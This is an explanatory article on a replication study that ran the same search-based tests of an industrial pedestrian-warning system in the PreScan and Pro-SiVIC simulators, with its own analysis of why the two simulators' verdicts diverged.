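# "Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic": Testing One Pedestrian-Detection System in Two Car Simulators

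## What did the study test, and how does the search for dangerous scenarios work?

An advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) is a car function that warns the driver or helps with driving. Engineers test much of this software in simulators, programs that compute how a virtual car, its sensors and its surroundings behave. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) asked whether different simulators give consistent test results, a question they believed nobody had yet studied. They ran the same automated tests on one industrial pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and found that the outcomes often differed.

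The study replicates a 2016 paper, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, in which Raja Ben Abdessalem, Shiva Nejati, Lionel Briand and Thomas Stifter tested the same warning system in PreScan alone. Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and Donghwan Shin, all of the University of Luxembourg, carried out the replication with Markus Borg of the Swedish research institute RISE and François-Xavier Jegaden of ESI Group, which makes Pro-SiVIC. They presented it in April 2021 at ICST, an academic conference on software testing.

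The title plays on two meanings of "twin". Monozygotic twins grow from a single fertilised egg and are genetically almost identical. A digital twin is a virtual representation of a physical thing, here a car and its surroundings in a simulator. Digital twins of the same car, built in two simulators, turned out to be similar but with clear differences.

### Why engineers test in simulation

Testing a pedestrian warning on a real road means sending a person or an animal across in front of an approaching car. In her doctoral thesis, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem (2019) argues that road tests are dangerous, slow and expensive, and that nobody can repeat a full one after every change to the software. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, count more than 1,400 autonomous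 vehicles on test in the United States, but still regard simulation as the only workable way to try them in conditions that are rare or too dangerous to stage.

Simulation had also entered draft safety standards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2019) covers hazards that arise without any component failing. It gives the example of an emergency brake whose radar picks up an echo from a drinks can or a manhole cover. The radar works as designed, but the car brakes hard for nothing, and the driver behind may run into it. The specification lists "Simulation of selected scenarios" as one of twelve methods that engineers can apply when they evaluate the remaining risk, which is milder than the recommendation Borg and colleagues describe. ISO (2022) has since replaced the specification with a full standard.

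### PeVi, the system under test

The warning system is called PeVi, short for "Pedestrian Detection Vision based" system. It was a case study from IEE, a Luxembourg company that supplies sensing systems to car makers. PeVi alerts the driver to people and animals ahead, especially in bad weather or poor light. It monitors a rectangle of road in front of the car, called the acute warning area. The rectangle's size depends on the car's speed and the shape of the road, and its length ranged from 60 to 168 m in the 2016 study. PeVi produces a warning in four steps.

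1. A sensor component supplies the position and speed of objects in or near the acute warning area, where "near" means within 0.2 m of its edge.
2. The same component computes the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if the car and the object both keep their present velocities.
3. If the time to collision is below a set threshold, the object's position goes to the camera component, which determines whether the object is a pedestrian.
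4. If it is, PeVi shows the driver a warning. It never brakes.

The camera-based recognition step therefore runs only on objects the sensor has already detected, so it cannot recognize a pedestrian the sensor misses.

Little is public about how PeVi works. It is a proprietary model in Simulink, a graphical programming environment for modelling control systems, and the researchers could not release it. According to the notes to the study's code, which mrksbrg published on GitHub as *Search-based Software Testing for ADAS in ESI Pro-SiVIC*, PeVi combines computer vision with characteristics of radar signals. Borg and colleagues do not say that it was a neural network, and the 2016 paper mentions only "image processing and object recognition algorithms". The neural networks in that paper's title are part of the testing method, not PeVi.

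The car manufacturers required PeVi to detect pedestrians in or near the acute warning area when the pedestrians were close to the car and there was a risk of collision. The manufacturers did not define "risk" or "close", so the researchers worked with PeVi's engineers to define both as quantities that a simulator can measure.

### From a scenario to three numbers

Each test is a short traffic scenario in which a car drives down a straight street at constant speed and one pedestrian, also moving at constant speed, crosses from the right. Five inputs determine everything that happens in the scenario.

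| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 1 to 25 m/s (3.6 to 90 km/h) |
| Pedestrian's starting distance ahead of the car | 20 to 85 m |
| Pedestrian's starting distance to the side | 2 to 15 m |
| Direction in which the pedestrian walks | 40° to 160° |
| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 to 5 m/s |

The simulator computes the scenario in small time steps. It stops when the car has driven 100 m, when the car has passed the pedestrian, or when the pedestrian has crossed the road. A warning from PeVi does not stop it, and no simulated driver reacts to one. From the record of all time steps the test program then takes three minimum values. These are the fitness functions, the numbers that the search tries to make as small as possible:

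- FF1, the smallest distance from the car to the pedestrian;
- FF2, the smallest distance from the acute warning area to the pedestrian, which is zero once the pedestrian is inside it;
- FF3, the smallest time to collision.

FF1 and FF2 depend on the positions of the car and the pedestrian. FF3 also depends on the sensor component, which provides the time to collision.

A worked example makes the numbers concrete. It is an illustration and not one of the study's scenarios, and it treats the car and the pedestrian as points. The car drives at 20 m/s. The pedestrian starts 50 m ahead and 5 m to the right, and walks straight across at 2 m/s. After *t* seconds the distance between them is

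D(t) = √((50 − 20t)² + (5 − 2t)²).

Both bracketed terms reach zero at *t* = 2.5 s. The car and pedestrian are then at the same point, so FF1 is 0. FF2 is also 0 because the pedestrian has walked into the warning area, and the time to collision has fallen from 2.5 s to 0.

Now let the pedestrian start 8 m to the right instead of 5. The car gets past first, and FF1 comes out at about 3 m. With a start at 6 m, FF1 is just under 1 m. Neither scenario ends in a collision, and a plain record of "hit" or "no hit" would treat them alike. The fitness function separates them: 6 m is nearer to disaster than 8 m, so it is worth trying something nearer still. An automatic search needs this kind of slope to follow. (The published code includes a script for the same sort of idealised calculation, which gives the value that FF1 ought to have if the simulator were perfect.)

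### How the search picks the next scenario

Engineers usually choose the scenarios by hand, but Ben Abdessalem and colleagues objected that hand-picked tests rarely expose a fault that nobody suspects. Testing every possible scenario would take too long. A PreScan simulation of PeVi took about 2 minutes on average in 2016, so even a very coarse grid, with three values for each of the five inputs, would take about eight hours to run through its 243 combinations.

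Search-based testing treats the choice of tests as an optimisation problem. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives a formal definition, in which each possible test is a point with *n* coordinates in a search domain D. A fitness function F assigns *m* numbers to each point, and an oracle O then sorts the tests into passes and failures. For PeVi, *n* is 5 and *m* is 3.

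The three fitness values can't sensibly be added together, because two are in metres and one is in seconds. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also wanted a set of tests that are dangerous in different ways, rather than a single worst case. They therefore compared scenarios using Pareto dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is no worse on any of the three values and strictly better on at least one. Lower values are better here, so a scenario A that scores 0.5 m, 0 m and 0.4 s dominates a scenario B that scores 2 m, 0 m and 0.9 s. If a third scenario scores 0.8 m, 0 m and 0.3 s, neither it nor A dominates the other, since it is worse on the first distance but better on time, and the search has reason to keep both. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the Pareto front.

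The algorithm that applies this rule is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm. Like other genetic algorithms it imitates breeding. With the settings that both studies used, it works like this:

1. Draw ten random scenarios from the permitted ranges. This is the first population.
2. Simulate each of them and compute FF1, FF2 and FF3.
3. Rank the scenarios by dominance. Where neither of two scenarios dominates the other, prefer the one whose fitness values lie further from those of its neighbours (its "crowding distance"), which keeps the population varied.
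4. Choose parents by small tournaments: pick two scenarios at random, and the better one wins.
5. Combine the five input values of two parents into two children. The chosen setting keeps the children fairly close to their parents.
6. Shift some of the children's values by a random amount, without leaving the permitted ranges. The mutation rate was 0.5, well above the usual advice, because early trials had favoured a search that explores more widely.
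7. Simulate the children, pool them with the older scenarios and keep the best ten.
8. Return to step 4 until the time runs out.

In the example above, a random shift in step 6 might move the pedestrian's starting point from 8 m to 6 m. The new scenario scores better than the old one on FF1, so it probably survives step 7 and becomes a parent in the next round.

Each run stopped after 150 minutes, a limit the researchers agreed with PeVi's supplier. At 2 minutes per simulation, a run has time for about 75 simulations. The first population uses ten, leaving 65 for about six and a half more generations. Individual simulations took between 1.2 and 3.4 minutes, so the actual number in a run could be anywhere from about 44 to 125. That allows very few generations by the standards of genetic algorithms, so Ben Abdessalem and colleagues chose a small population to leave time for more.

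The method is still in use. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran NSGA-II with a population of 20 and a three-hour time limit on a scenario in which a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of an automated car.

### What the 2016 study found

To test whether such a short search is better than luck, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran three methods 40 times each, for 150 minutes per run: random search, NSGA-II, and a variant of NSGA-II with surrogate models. These are neural networks that predict a scenario's fitness values, so that the algorithm can discard unpromising candidates without simulating them. The variant needed 7.9 simulations per generation on average, compared with ten for plain NSGA-II.

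The researchers compared the methods by hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible fitness values a set of solutions covers. From the thirtieth minute to the end, the variant with surrogate models was significantly better than random search, by a large margin. Its average was also higher than that of plain NSGA-II, but the difference was not statistically significant. To choose and check the variant's neural networks, the researchers simulated 1,000 scenarios. At 2 minutes each, that is about 33 hours of simulation, which must have been additional to the 150 minutes allowed for the search.

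This matters for the replication because Borg and colleagues describe only plain NSGA-II, without surrogate models. They cite the 2016 experiments as proof that NSGA-II beats random search, but the significance test in the 2016 paper compared random search with the variant that uses surrogates. The plain algorithm probably beats random search too, since the two versions performed similarly, but the evidence is indirect. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues themselves warned that a single run of plain NSGA-II can turn out badly, and a tester in industry will often have time for only one.

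The searches produced scenarios in which PeVi failed to detect a pedestrian in the acute warning area, or detected the pedestrian only just before the collision. An expert at the partner company confirmed that manual testing had not found these cases before. Many of them involved fog, snow, curved roads or roadside objects, which the researchers had to set by hand in PreScan. The replication left these out and used only a bare, straight road in normal conditions.

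### When a dangerous scenario counts as a failure

None of the three fitness functions includes PeVi's detection result, a point made explicit in the notes to the code. The functions measure how close the pedestrian came to the car or to the warning area, and how little time was left. The search therefore moves toward collisions whether or not PeVi detects the pedestrian. It would follow the same path if the recognition step gave random answers, as long as the sensor stayed the same.

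The researchers use PeVi's output afterwards, when they sort the results. Borg and colleagues call a scenario critical if it ends in a collision or a near miss, which they define as an FF1 of at most 1 m or an FF3 of at most 0.5 s. A car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in half a second. A safety violation is a critical scenario in which PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian. The collision in the worked example is therefore critical regardless of PeVi's output, but it is a safety violation only if PeVi misses the pedestrian.

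The definition counts a warning 0.2 seconds before impact as a detection, just like one 2 seconds before, although only the earlier warning could save the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a driver could still react requires knowing the time between detection and collision. The 2016 paper listed very late detections among PeVi's failures, but the replication does not count them as safety violations, so its counts probably understate how often PeVi would have been useless to a driver.

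As Borg and colleagues point out, a safety violation may come from an error in the simulator or in another company's model of a sensor or camera, rather than in PeVi. A test in one simulator cannot show which is at fault.

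## Did the same scenarios give the same results in both simulators?

The same scenarios often gave different results. When Borg and colleagues reran 400 dangerous scenarios from PreScan in Pro-SiVIC, the verdict on whether PeVi had committed a safety violation stayed the same in 211. When they reran 400 scenarios from Pro-SiVIC in PreScan, it stayed the same in 376. These numbers are meaningful only if the two set-ups differ in little besides the simulator, so the researchers worked hard to make them otherwise alike.

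### Moving PeVi to a second simulator

The researchers worked with the lead developer of the 2016 study to port the tests during a two-month research visit. They reused PeVi without changing it. The remaining work was mainly configuring Pro-SiVIC's sensor model and converting its data into PeVi's input formats. The car starts at different coordinates in the two virtual worlds, so a translation function converts each scenario's positions, angles and speeds from one simulator to the other.

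The researchers kept the scene simple so that as little as possible could differ between the simulators. They built a new street in PreScan, without the buildings of the 2016 version, and switched off the pedestrian's shadow. Pro-SiVIC's users normally assemble scenes from ready-made parts, so the researchers took a straight stretch of road from one of its standard scenes and gave it a similar sky and lighting. Some visible differences remained. PreScan's default pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman in different clothes who pumps her arms like a sprinter. Mountains hide the horizon in Pro-SiVIC, and only its road has a narrow dirt shoulder.

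The two simulators also exchange data with PeVi differently. PreScan uses Simulink internally, so PeVi and the simulator read and write the same variables in one shared workspace and stay synchronized. Pro-SiVIC does not depend on Simulink. Its virtual car and sensors broadcast a message every 40 ms without waiting for PeVi to process it.

Simulink could not keep up with this rate and lost about every fifth message, which left gaps of 80 ms in PeVi's data. A car at 25 m/s, the highest speed in the tests, travels 2 m in 80 ms, and the distance limit for a near miss is 1 m. A lost message could therefore hide when the car came closest to the pedestrian, so Borg and colleagues ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and kept the most frequent value of each fitness function. If messages are lost at random, the one with the smallest value arrives in about 16 of 20 runs, so the most frequent value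 should be the right one. They found that the results no longer depended on the losses, partly because a lost message usually resembled the ones just before and after it.

It is less clear whether the remedy also protected the search. Ecosyste.ms' *adas-pro-sivic*, an entry in a public index of open-source software, includes an outline of the search from the project's notes. In that outline, the algorithm ranks each new scenario after simulating it only once. If the search ran that way, lost messages may have influenced it slightly, even if the 20 repeats later removed their effect from the figures.

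### Forty searches in each simulator

The researchers ran NSGA-II 40 times in each simulator, using the same settings and 150-minute limit as the 2016 study. Each run ended with a population of ten scenarios, for a total of 400 per simulator. They then ran each of the 800 scenarios in the other simulator.

The licences for the two simulators belonged to different organisations and worked only on particular machines, so PreScan ran on a laptop and Pro-SiVIC on a desktop computer with twice the memory. Borg and colleagues think this difference is harmless because they do not compare the simulators' speed. However, each search was limited by time rather than by number of simulations, so a faster set-up could complete more generations, which may have affected the quality of the searches. The difference should matter much less for the reruns, because their scenarios were already fixed.

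All 800 scenarios turned out to be critical, meaning that each ended in a collision or a near miss.

| Result of the searches | PreScan | Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Critical scenarios | 400 | 400 |
| Safety violations | 229 (57.3%) | 236 (59.0%) |
| Critical scenarios in which PeVi detected the pedestrian | 171 (42.8%) | 164 (41.0%) |
| Collisions | 396 (99.0%) | 345 (86.3%) |

The 57% and 59% come from a two-and-a-half-hour search for collisions, so they are not failure rates for ordinary traffic. The detections don't represent avoided accidents either, since warnings have no effect in these simulations and every scenario in which PeVi detected the pedestrian still ended in a collision.

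We can infer by subtraction that every near miss was a safety violation, and that there were 4 in PreScan and 55 in Pro-SiVIC. The total number of violations was similar, with 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC, but nearly all of PreScan's were collisions, while almost a quarter of Pro-SiVIC's were near misses.

The researchers also compared the searches by hypervolume, as in the 2016 study. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the measure, defines it more exactly as the size of the region that a set of solutions dominates, up to a chosen reference point. In an invented example with two fitness values instead of three, the reference point is (4, 4). A scenario that scores (1, 2) dominates a rectangle of 3 × 2 = 6, and one that scores (2, 1) dominates another rectangle of 6. The rectangles overlap in a square of 2 × 2 = 4, so the pair has a hypervolume of 6 + 6 − 4 = 8. Two copies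 of either scenario would have a hypervolume of only 6. A set therefore scores higher when its scenarios are both dangerous and different from one another.

A Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the values in two groups, showed no significant difference between the 40 hypervolumes from PreScan and the 40 from Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues conclude that the scenarios were of comparable quality, but the test supports this only weakly. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had attributed a non-significant result of their own to the small number of runs, also 40, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Each hypervolume also comes from one simulator's own measurements, so two searches can score equally well with quite different scenarios.

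The first result does show that the search method also works in Pro-SiVIC, where it produces collisions and missed pedestrians. The replication did not include a random search, so it is unknown how much better the method does there than random testing.

### Two diagnoses of the same system

An engineer can do little with a list of 229 failures without knowing what they have in common, so the researchers trained a decision tree on the 400 scenarios from each simulator. The tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the five inputs that separates the safety violations from the other scenarios as cleanly as possible.

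For PreScan, the tree splits first on the car's speed. In 181 of the 229 violations, the car drove faster than 18.92 m/s (68 km/h). Another 45 involved a slower car and a pedestrian walking at an angle of more than 120.24°. That branch also contained scenarios without a violation, so Borg and colleagues did not accept it as an explanation.

In the Pro-SiVIC tree, by contrast, most violations involved a pedestrian walking at an angle of at least 100.52° and a speed of at least 1.17 m/s. The speed condition excludes hardly anything, since no pedestrian in the tests walked slower than 1 m/s. An engineer using only PreScan would therefore look first at fast cars, while one using only Pro-SiVIC would look first at the pedestrian's direction.

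Individual inputs showed similar mismatches. The PreScan searches ended with no scenarios in which the car drove slower than 10 m/s, while the Pro-SiVIC searches ended with some. Violations in Pro-SiVIC clustered at car speeds of 15 to 17 m/s and, separately, at pedestrian speeds around 4.4 m/s, but neither cluster appeared in PreScan. Small clusters like these deserve some caution because the ten scenarios from one run descend from the same few parents and tend to resemble each other. 400 such scenarios therefore carry less information than 400 independent draws would.

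In both simulators, every scenario in which the car drove at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or more resulted in a safety violation. Borg and colleagues call this the only consistent conclusion about PeVi's failures.

### The reruns

The searches explored each simulator separately, so they produced a different set of scenarios for each. The reruns compare results for the same scenario in both simulators.

| Original result | Scenarios | Rerun: safety violation | Rerun: critical, PeVi detects the pedestrian | Rerun: not critical |
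|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC** | | | | |
| Safety violation | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Detection | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| **From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan** | | | | |
| Safety violation | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Detection | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

(The paper's text at one point places the 100 scenarios in the last row in Pro-SiVIC, but these reruns took place in PreScan.)

Borg and colleagues give no overall rate of agreement, but their counts can be used to calculate how often the two simulators agreed on whether a scenario was a violation. Of the 400 PreScan scenarios, 78 were violations in both simulators and 133 (114 + 19) were violations in neither, so the simulators agreed on 211, or 52.8%. They agreed on 376 (212 + 164) of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios, or 94.0%.

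Some matches would occur by chance even if the verdicts had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e the share to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the PreScan scenarios, 229 of the 400 were violations in PreScan and 78 + 38 = 116 in Pro-SiVIC. Chance alone would then give matching verdicts in 0.5725 × 0.29 + 0.4275 × 0.71 = 0.470 of the cases, and kappa comes to (0.528 − 0.470) / (1 − 0.470), or about 0.11. The same calculation for the Pro-SiVIC scenarios gives about 0.88.

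A kappa of 0.11 is very low. Of the scenarios with a violation in PreScan, 34% also had one in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 22% of those in which PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan. Guessing "no violation" every time would have correctly predicted the Pro-SiVIC result in 284 of the 400 cases, whereas using the PreScan result as the prediction was correct in 211.

### Why one direction looks so much better

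When the simulator changed, 125 PreScan scenarios were no longer critical in Pro-SiVIC, and 124 Pro-SiVIC scenarios were no longer critical in PreScan. In both cases, nearly a third of the collisions and near misses disappeared. Because these counts are almost the same, they don't explain the difference between 211 and 376.

Of the 125 PreScan scenarios that dropped out, 106 had been safety violations, so their verdict changed. Only 24 of the 124 Pro-SiVIC scenarios that dropped out had been violations. In the other 100, PeVi had detected the pedestrian, and a scenario with a detection counts as "no violation" whether or not it stays critical. Comparing only violation with no violation therefore misses much of the disagreement. With three outcomes kept separate (violation, critical with a detection, not critical), the result stayed the same for 192 of the PreScan scenarios (48%) and 276 of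 the Pro-SiVIC ones (69%). This gap is much smaller than with the two-way verdict, where the figures were 53% and 94%.

Changes in detection explain the rest. Among the 275 PreScan scenarios that stayed critical, PeVi's detection result flipped in 83. In 45 of them, PeVi missed the pedestrian in PreScan but detected the pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC, and in the other 38 the reverse happened. Detection did not flip in any of the 276 Pro-SiVIC scenarios that stayed critical. Going from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC changed 165 more verdicts than going in the opposite direction. Violations that stopped being critical account for 82 of these, and flipped detections account for 83.

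This asymmetry is odd because a rerun in either direction compares the same scenario in two simulators. If each simulator always gave the same result for the same inputs, the asymmetry would have to come from the scenarios themselves. The PreScan searches would have reached a region of the inputs where PeVi's detection differs between the simulators, and the Pro-SiVIC searches would not have. In that case, the 94% would apply only to those 400 scenarios and would not measure how well PreScan reproduces Pro-SiVIC in general.

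The reruns also weaken the one diagnosis that the two simulators shared. Only 78 of PreScan's 229 violations recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Even if all 78 belonged to the 181 violations with a car faster than 68 km/h, the other 103 of those 181 did not recur. (The tree splits at 68 km/h and the shared diagnosis begins at 72, so some of these cars may fall just below it.)

PeVi may still fail in Pro-SiVIC whenever a fast car comes close to a pedestrian. It went from a miss to a detection in only 45 scenarios in total, so at least 58 of the 103 must have stopped being critical instead. But a fast car in a PreScan violation was a poor predictor of a violation in Pro-SiVIC with the same inputs, and "PeVi fails at 72 km/h or more" holds only for the scenarios that each search picked in its own simulator.

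### How far the measurements moved

The researchers also recorded how much the three fitness functions changed when a scenario moved to the other simulator. The paper uses slightly different cut-offs for the two directions, so the columns below do not match exactly.

| Change in | PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | Pro-SiVIC to PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| FF1 (distance to the car) | 4 m or more in 62 scenarios (15.5%) | 5 m or more in 59 (14.8%) |
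| FF2 (distance to the warning area) | 1 m or more in 48 (12.0%) | more than 1 m in 52 (13.0%) |
| FF3 (time to collision), small changes | 0.5 s or less in 214 (53.5%) | 0.5 s or less in 156 (39.0%) |
| FF3 (time to collision), large changes | 3.5 s or more in 118 (29.5%) | more than 3.5 s in 195 (48.8%) |

The paper gives 41.3% for the 156 scenarios, but that percentage would fit a count of 165, so one of the two figures is a misprint. The pattern is the same either way.

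FF2 was the most consistent of the three, and FF1 was mostly consistent, with a minority of large outliers. FF2's consistency may come partly from being defined as zero anywhere inside the long warning area, so many scenarios could score zero in both simulators even if the pedestrian's path differed by several metres.

FF3 was by far the least consistent. Its changes were mostly either very small or close to 4 s because of a choice in PeVi's implementation. A value of 4 s can mean that the pedestrian stayed far away throughout or that the sensor did not detect the pedestrian at all. A change of nearly 4 s therefore means that the sensor registered an imminent collision in one simulator and nothing close in the other.

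According to the published counts, FF3, the shortest recorded time to collision, changed by more than 3.5 s in 195 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, but only 124 stopped being critical. At least 71 were therefore critical in both simulators, even though FF3 was above 3.5 s in one of the two. In that simulator, they can have counted as critical only because the car hit the pedestrian or passed within 1 m. Since the pedestrian was that close, the high FF3 probably means that the sensor missed them.

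PeVi cannot recognize a pedestrian that the sensor misses, so these scenarios would have been safety violations in that simulator. No detection flipped in this direction, so they must have been violations in the other simulator too. There the sensor did register the pedestrian, and PeVi presumably failed at the recognition step. If so, at least 71 of the 376 matching verdicts had different causes in the two simulators, and an engineer repairing PeVi would have looked for the fault in the wrong place in one of them.

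## Why did the simulators disagree, and how far can the finding be trusted?

Borg and colleagues suggest that the verdicts may have changed because the simulators move the pedestrian differently, because their sensor models differ, or partly because of how PeVi is implemented. The communication link and random variation between runs are also possible causes. Three of these five causes cannot affect every measurement equally, so the published counts help to tell them apart.

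| Possible cause | Distances (FF1, FF2) | Time to collision (FF3) | PeVi's detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of motion | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensor models | no | yes | yes |
| PeVi's implementation | no | only through the 4 s default | yes |
| Communication link | slightly, if messages go missing | yes | possibly |
| Random variation | yes | yes | yes |

### Collisions that became misses

PeVi never brakes or steers, and the pedestrian never reacts to the car. Neither the sensors nor PeVi can change how the car or the pedestrian moves during a scenario, so they cannot cause a difference in FF1.

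Many of these disagreements were large, which the paper does not point out. A scenario stopped being critical only if its rerun had no collision, FF1 was above 1 m and FF3 was above 0.5 s. Since 396 of the 400 PreScan scenarios were collisions, at least 121 of the 125 that stopped being critical had been collisions. In the other direction, at least 100 of the 124 that stopped being critical had been collisions, because every scenario in which PeVi detected the pedestrian had ended in one. So in at least 221 of the 800 reruns, the car hit the pedestrian in one simulator and missed by more than a metre in the other.

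A small difference in timing is enough to do this. In the worked example, the car drives at 20 m/s and meets a pedestrian who starts 50 m ahead and 5 m to the side and walks at 2 m/s. Suppose the pedestrian sets off 0.5 s late. The distance becomes

D(t) = √((50 − 20t)² + (6 − 2t)²),

and its minimum, FF1, is about 1.0 m, the limit for a near miss. With a delay of 1 s, FF1 is about 2.0 m. A pedestrian who takes a full second to accelerate evenly to walking speed falls behind by as much as one who starts half a second late, so two simulators could differ this much merely in how a figure begins to walk. At 5 m/s, the highest pedestrian speed in the tests, a delay of 0.2 s has the same effect.

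Timing is a less likely explanation for the largest differences. A delay can't change FF1 by more than the distance the pedestrian walks during the delay. FF1 changed by 5 m or more in 59 Pro-SiVIC scenarios, which would require a delay of at least one second even with the fastest pedestrian. An error in direction could also cause a change that large, since 20° over a 15 m walk moves the end point by about 5 m. An error in converting scenarios between the two virtual worlds is therefore possible, though the paper gives no evidence of one.

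The five inputs determine both paths, so simple geometry gives the FF1 that each scenario should have. Comparing these expected values with the simulators' results would have shown which simulator departed from the specified movement, and by how much. The code from mrksbrg includes a script that can calculate the expected values for a whole file of scenarios, but the paper reports no such comparison.

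### What the sensors and PeVi can explain

The FF3 differences have two peaks because of the default value of 4 s. When only one simulator's sensor detects the pedestrian, this default makes a yes-or-no disagreement look like a large timing error. A pedestrian who stays far from the car also produces 4 s, so the sensors may not explain every jump. But FF3 changed by more than 3.5 s in 195 of the Pro-SiVIC scenarios, while FF1 changed by 5 m or more in only 59. The sensors are the likelier explanation for many of the rest, especially the 71 or more that remained critical in both simulators. The paper gives only the size of each change, so readers cannot tell which simulator's sensor missed the pedestrian.

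The researchers configured the sensors as similarly as they could, but they could not control the modelling of the camera optics, the sensor resolution or how strongly a pedestrian's body reflects radar. They describe PreScan as stronger on physics and mechanics and Pro-SiVIC as stronger on sensors, but did not measure either.

PeVi was the same Simulink model in both set-ups, so it cannot have created a difference by itself, though it can magnify one. If the time to collision is just below PeVi's threshold in one simulator and just above it in the other, the camera component examines the pedestrian in only one of them. The 83 flipped detections could have arisen this way, or because the camera component received different pictures from the two simulators. A record of how far each scenario got through PeVi's four steps would have distinguished between these causes.

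Borg and colleagues suspect that a search using only FF1 and FF2 would give more consistent results, because the sensors would no longer influence it. However, dropping FF3 would not remove the 221 collisions that became misses, because those are differences in distance.

### Did the lost messages matter?

A car at 20 m/s moves 0.8 m in the 40 ms between Pro-SiVIC messages, or 1.6 m in 80 ms if a message is lost. At worst, the closest approach falls midway between two messages, when the car is 0.4 m from its nearest recorded position, or 0.8 m if a message is lost.

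A direct hit would therefore still appear as a distance below 1 m, but a car that passes at 0.9 m could appear to pass at √(0.9² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.2 m and no longer count as a near miss. The link would have to lose nine messages in a row to turn a direct hit at this speed into a reading of 4 m. If one message in five goes missing at random, the chance of that at any given moment is about one in two million.

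Lost messages could therefore have changed the result in a few borderline cases, but they could not have produced the large differences in FF1. The researchers also kept the most frequent value from 20 runs, which guards against the borderline cases too. Their claim that message loss did not matter is convincing for the distances. It is less certain for the detections, because they describe taking the most frequent value only for the fitness values and do not explain what they did if PeVi detected the pedestrian in some runs but not in others.

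### Why the most dangerous scenarios are fragile

A collision has the lowest possible FF1, so any change in the movements can only raise it or leave it the same. The search had selected scenarios for low FF1. All 800 were critical to begin with, so the number of critical scenarios could only fall or stay the same in the reruns.

Some ordinary scenarios would become more dangerous in the second simulator and others less, but most would stay far from the limit in both. The loss of 31% of the critical scenarios therefore does not measure how often PreScan and Pro-SiVIC give different results for traffic in general. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, recommends separating routine scenarios from those near the boundary between pass and fail when comparing simulated and physical tests.

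This kind of fragility should affect both directions about equally, which fits well with the 125 and 124 scenarios lost. It does not explain why PeVi's detection flipped in 83 of 275 scenarios in one direction and in none of 276 in the other.

Random errors that are equally likely in every scenario don't explain it either. None of the 276 scenarios flipped, which would put the flip rate below about 1% with 95% confidence if the scenarios were independent. Scenarios from the same search resemble each other, but even counting each of the 40 searches as a single case gives an upper limit of about 7%. The flip rate in the other direction was 30%. Either the PreScan searches found a region of the inputs where detection is unstable, or something in the set-up changed between the two batches of reruns.

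### The limits of the comparison

The study tested one warning system on one bare, straight road in PreScan 2019.1 and Pro-SiVIC 2018.0. Newer versions of the simulators may agree more or less closely. Borg and colleagues see no reason to expect the discrepancies to disappear in more complex scenes. That seems reasonable, since such scenes contain more that the simulators could model differently. The researchers do not claim that other pairs of simulators would differ by the same amount.

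No real car drove any of the scenarios, so the study cannot show which simulator was closer to reality. Outsiders can't fully repeat the study because PeVi is proprietary. The published code replaces it with a stand-in that returns a random detection and a constant time to collision of 4 s. Someone with a Pro-SiVIC licence could use this code to check the distances, but not FF3 or the safety violations.

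### How much could be flaky simulation?

The researchers did not report how often a scenario gives a different result when rerun in the same simulator, so some of the disagreement between PreScan and Pro-SiVIC may come from variation between runs rather than differences between the simulators.

Two of the study's authors later helped measure this problem in other simulators. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) ran random tests ten times each in the open-source simulators CARLA and BeamNG, using five combinations of simulator, driving system and type of test. They counted a test as flaky for a requirement, such as staying in lane or keeping a safe distance, if it passed in some runs and failed in others.

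Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, also ran each scenario ten times. They used CARLA, with a neural network called TransFuser++ driving the car, and a simpler simulator called MetaDrive. They define flakiness more broadly, counting a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any kind changes, even from one collision to two. They repeated the experiment with newer software and other scenarios in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*.

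| Study | Set-up | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16%, depending on the requirement |
| | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot, town with traffic | 1,000 | 22–74% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, first study | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 128 | 31.3% |
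| | MetaDrive | 200 | 0% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues, follow-up | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| | MetaDrive | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The range is very wide, and the two BeamNG rows show that it depends heavily on the scene. Measurement also causes some of the flakiness. In the most variable scenario of the first study by Osikowicz and colleagues, a software bug made the car drive through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA reported anywhere from zero to five collisions.

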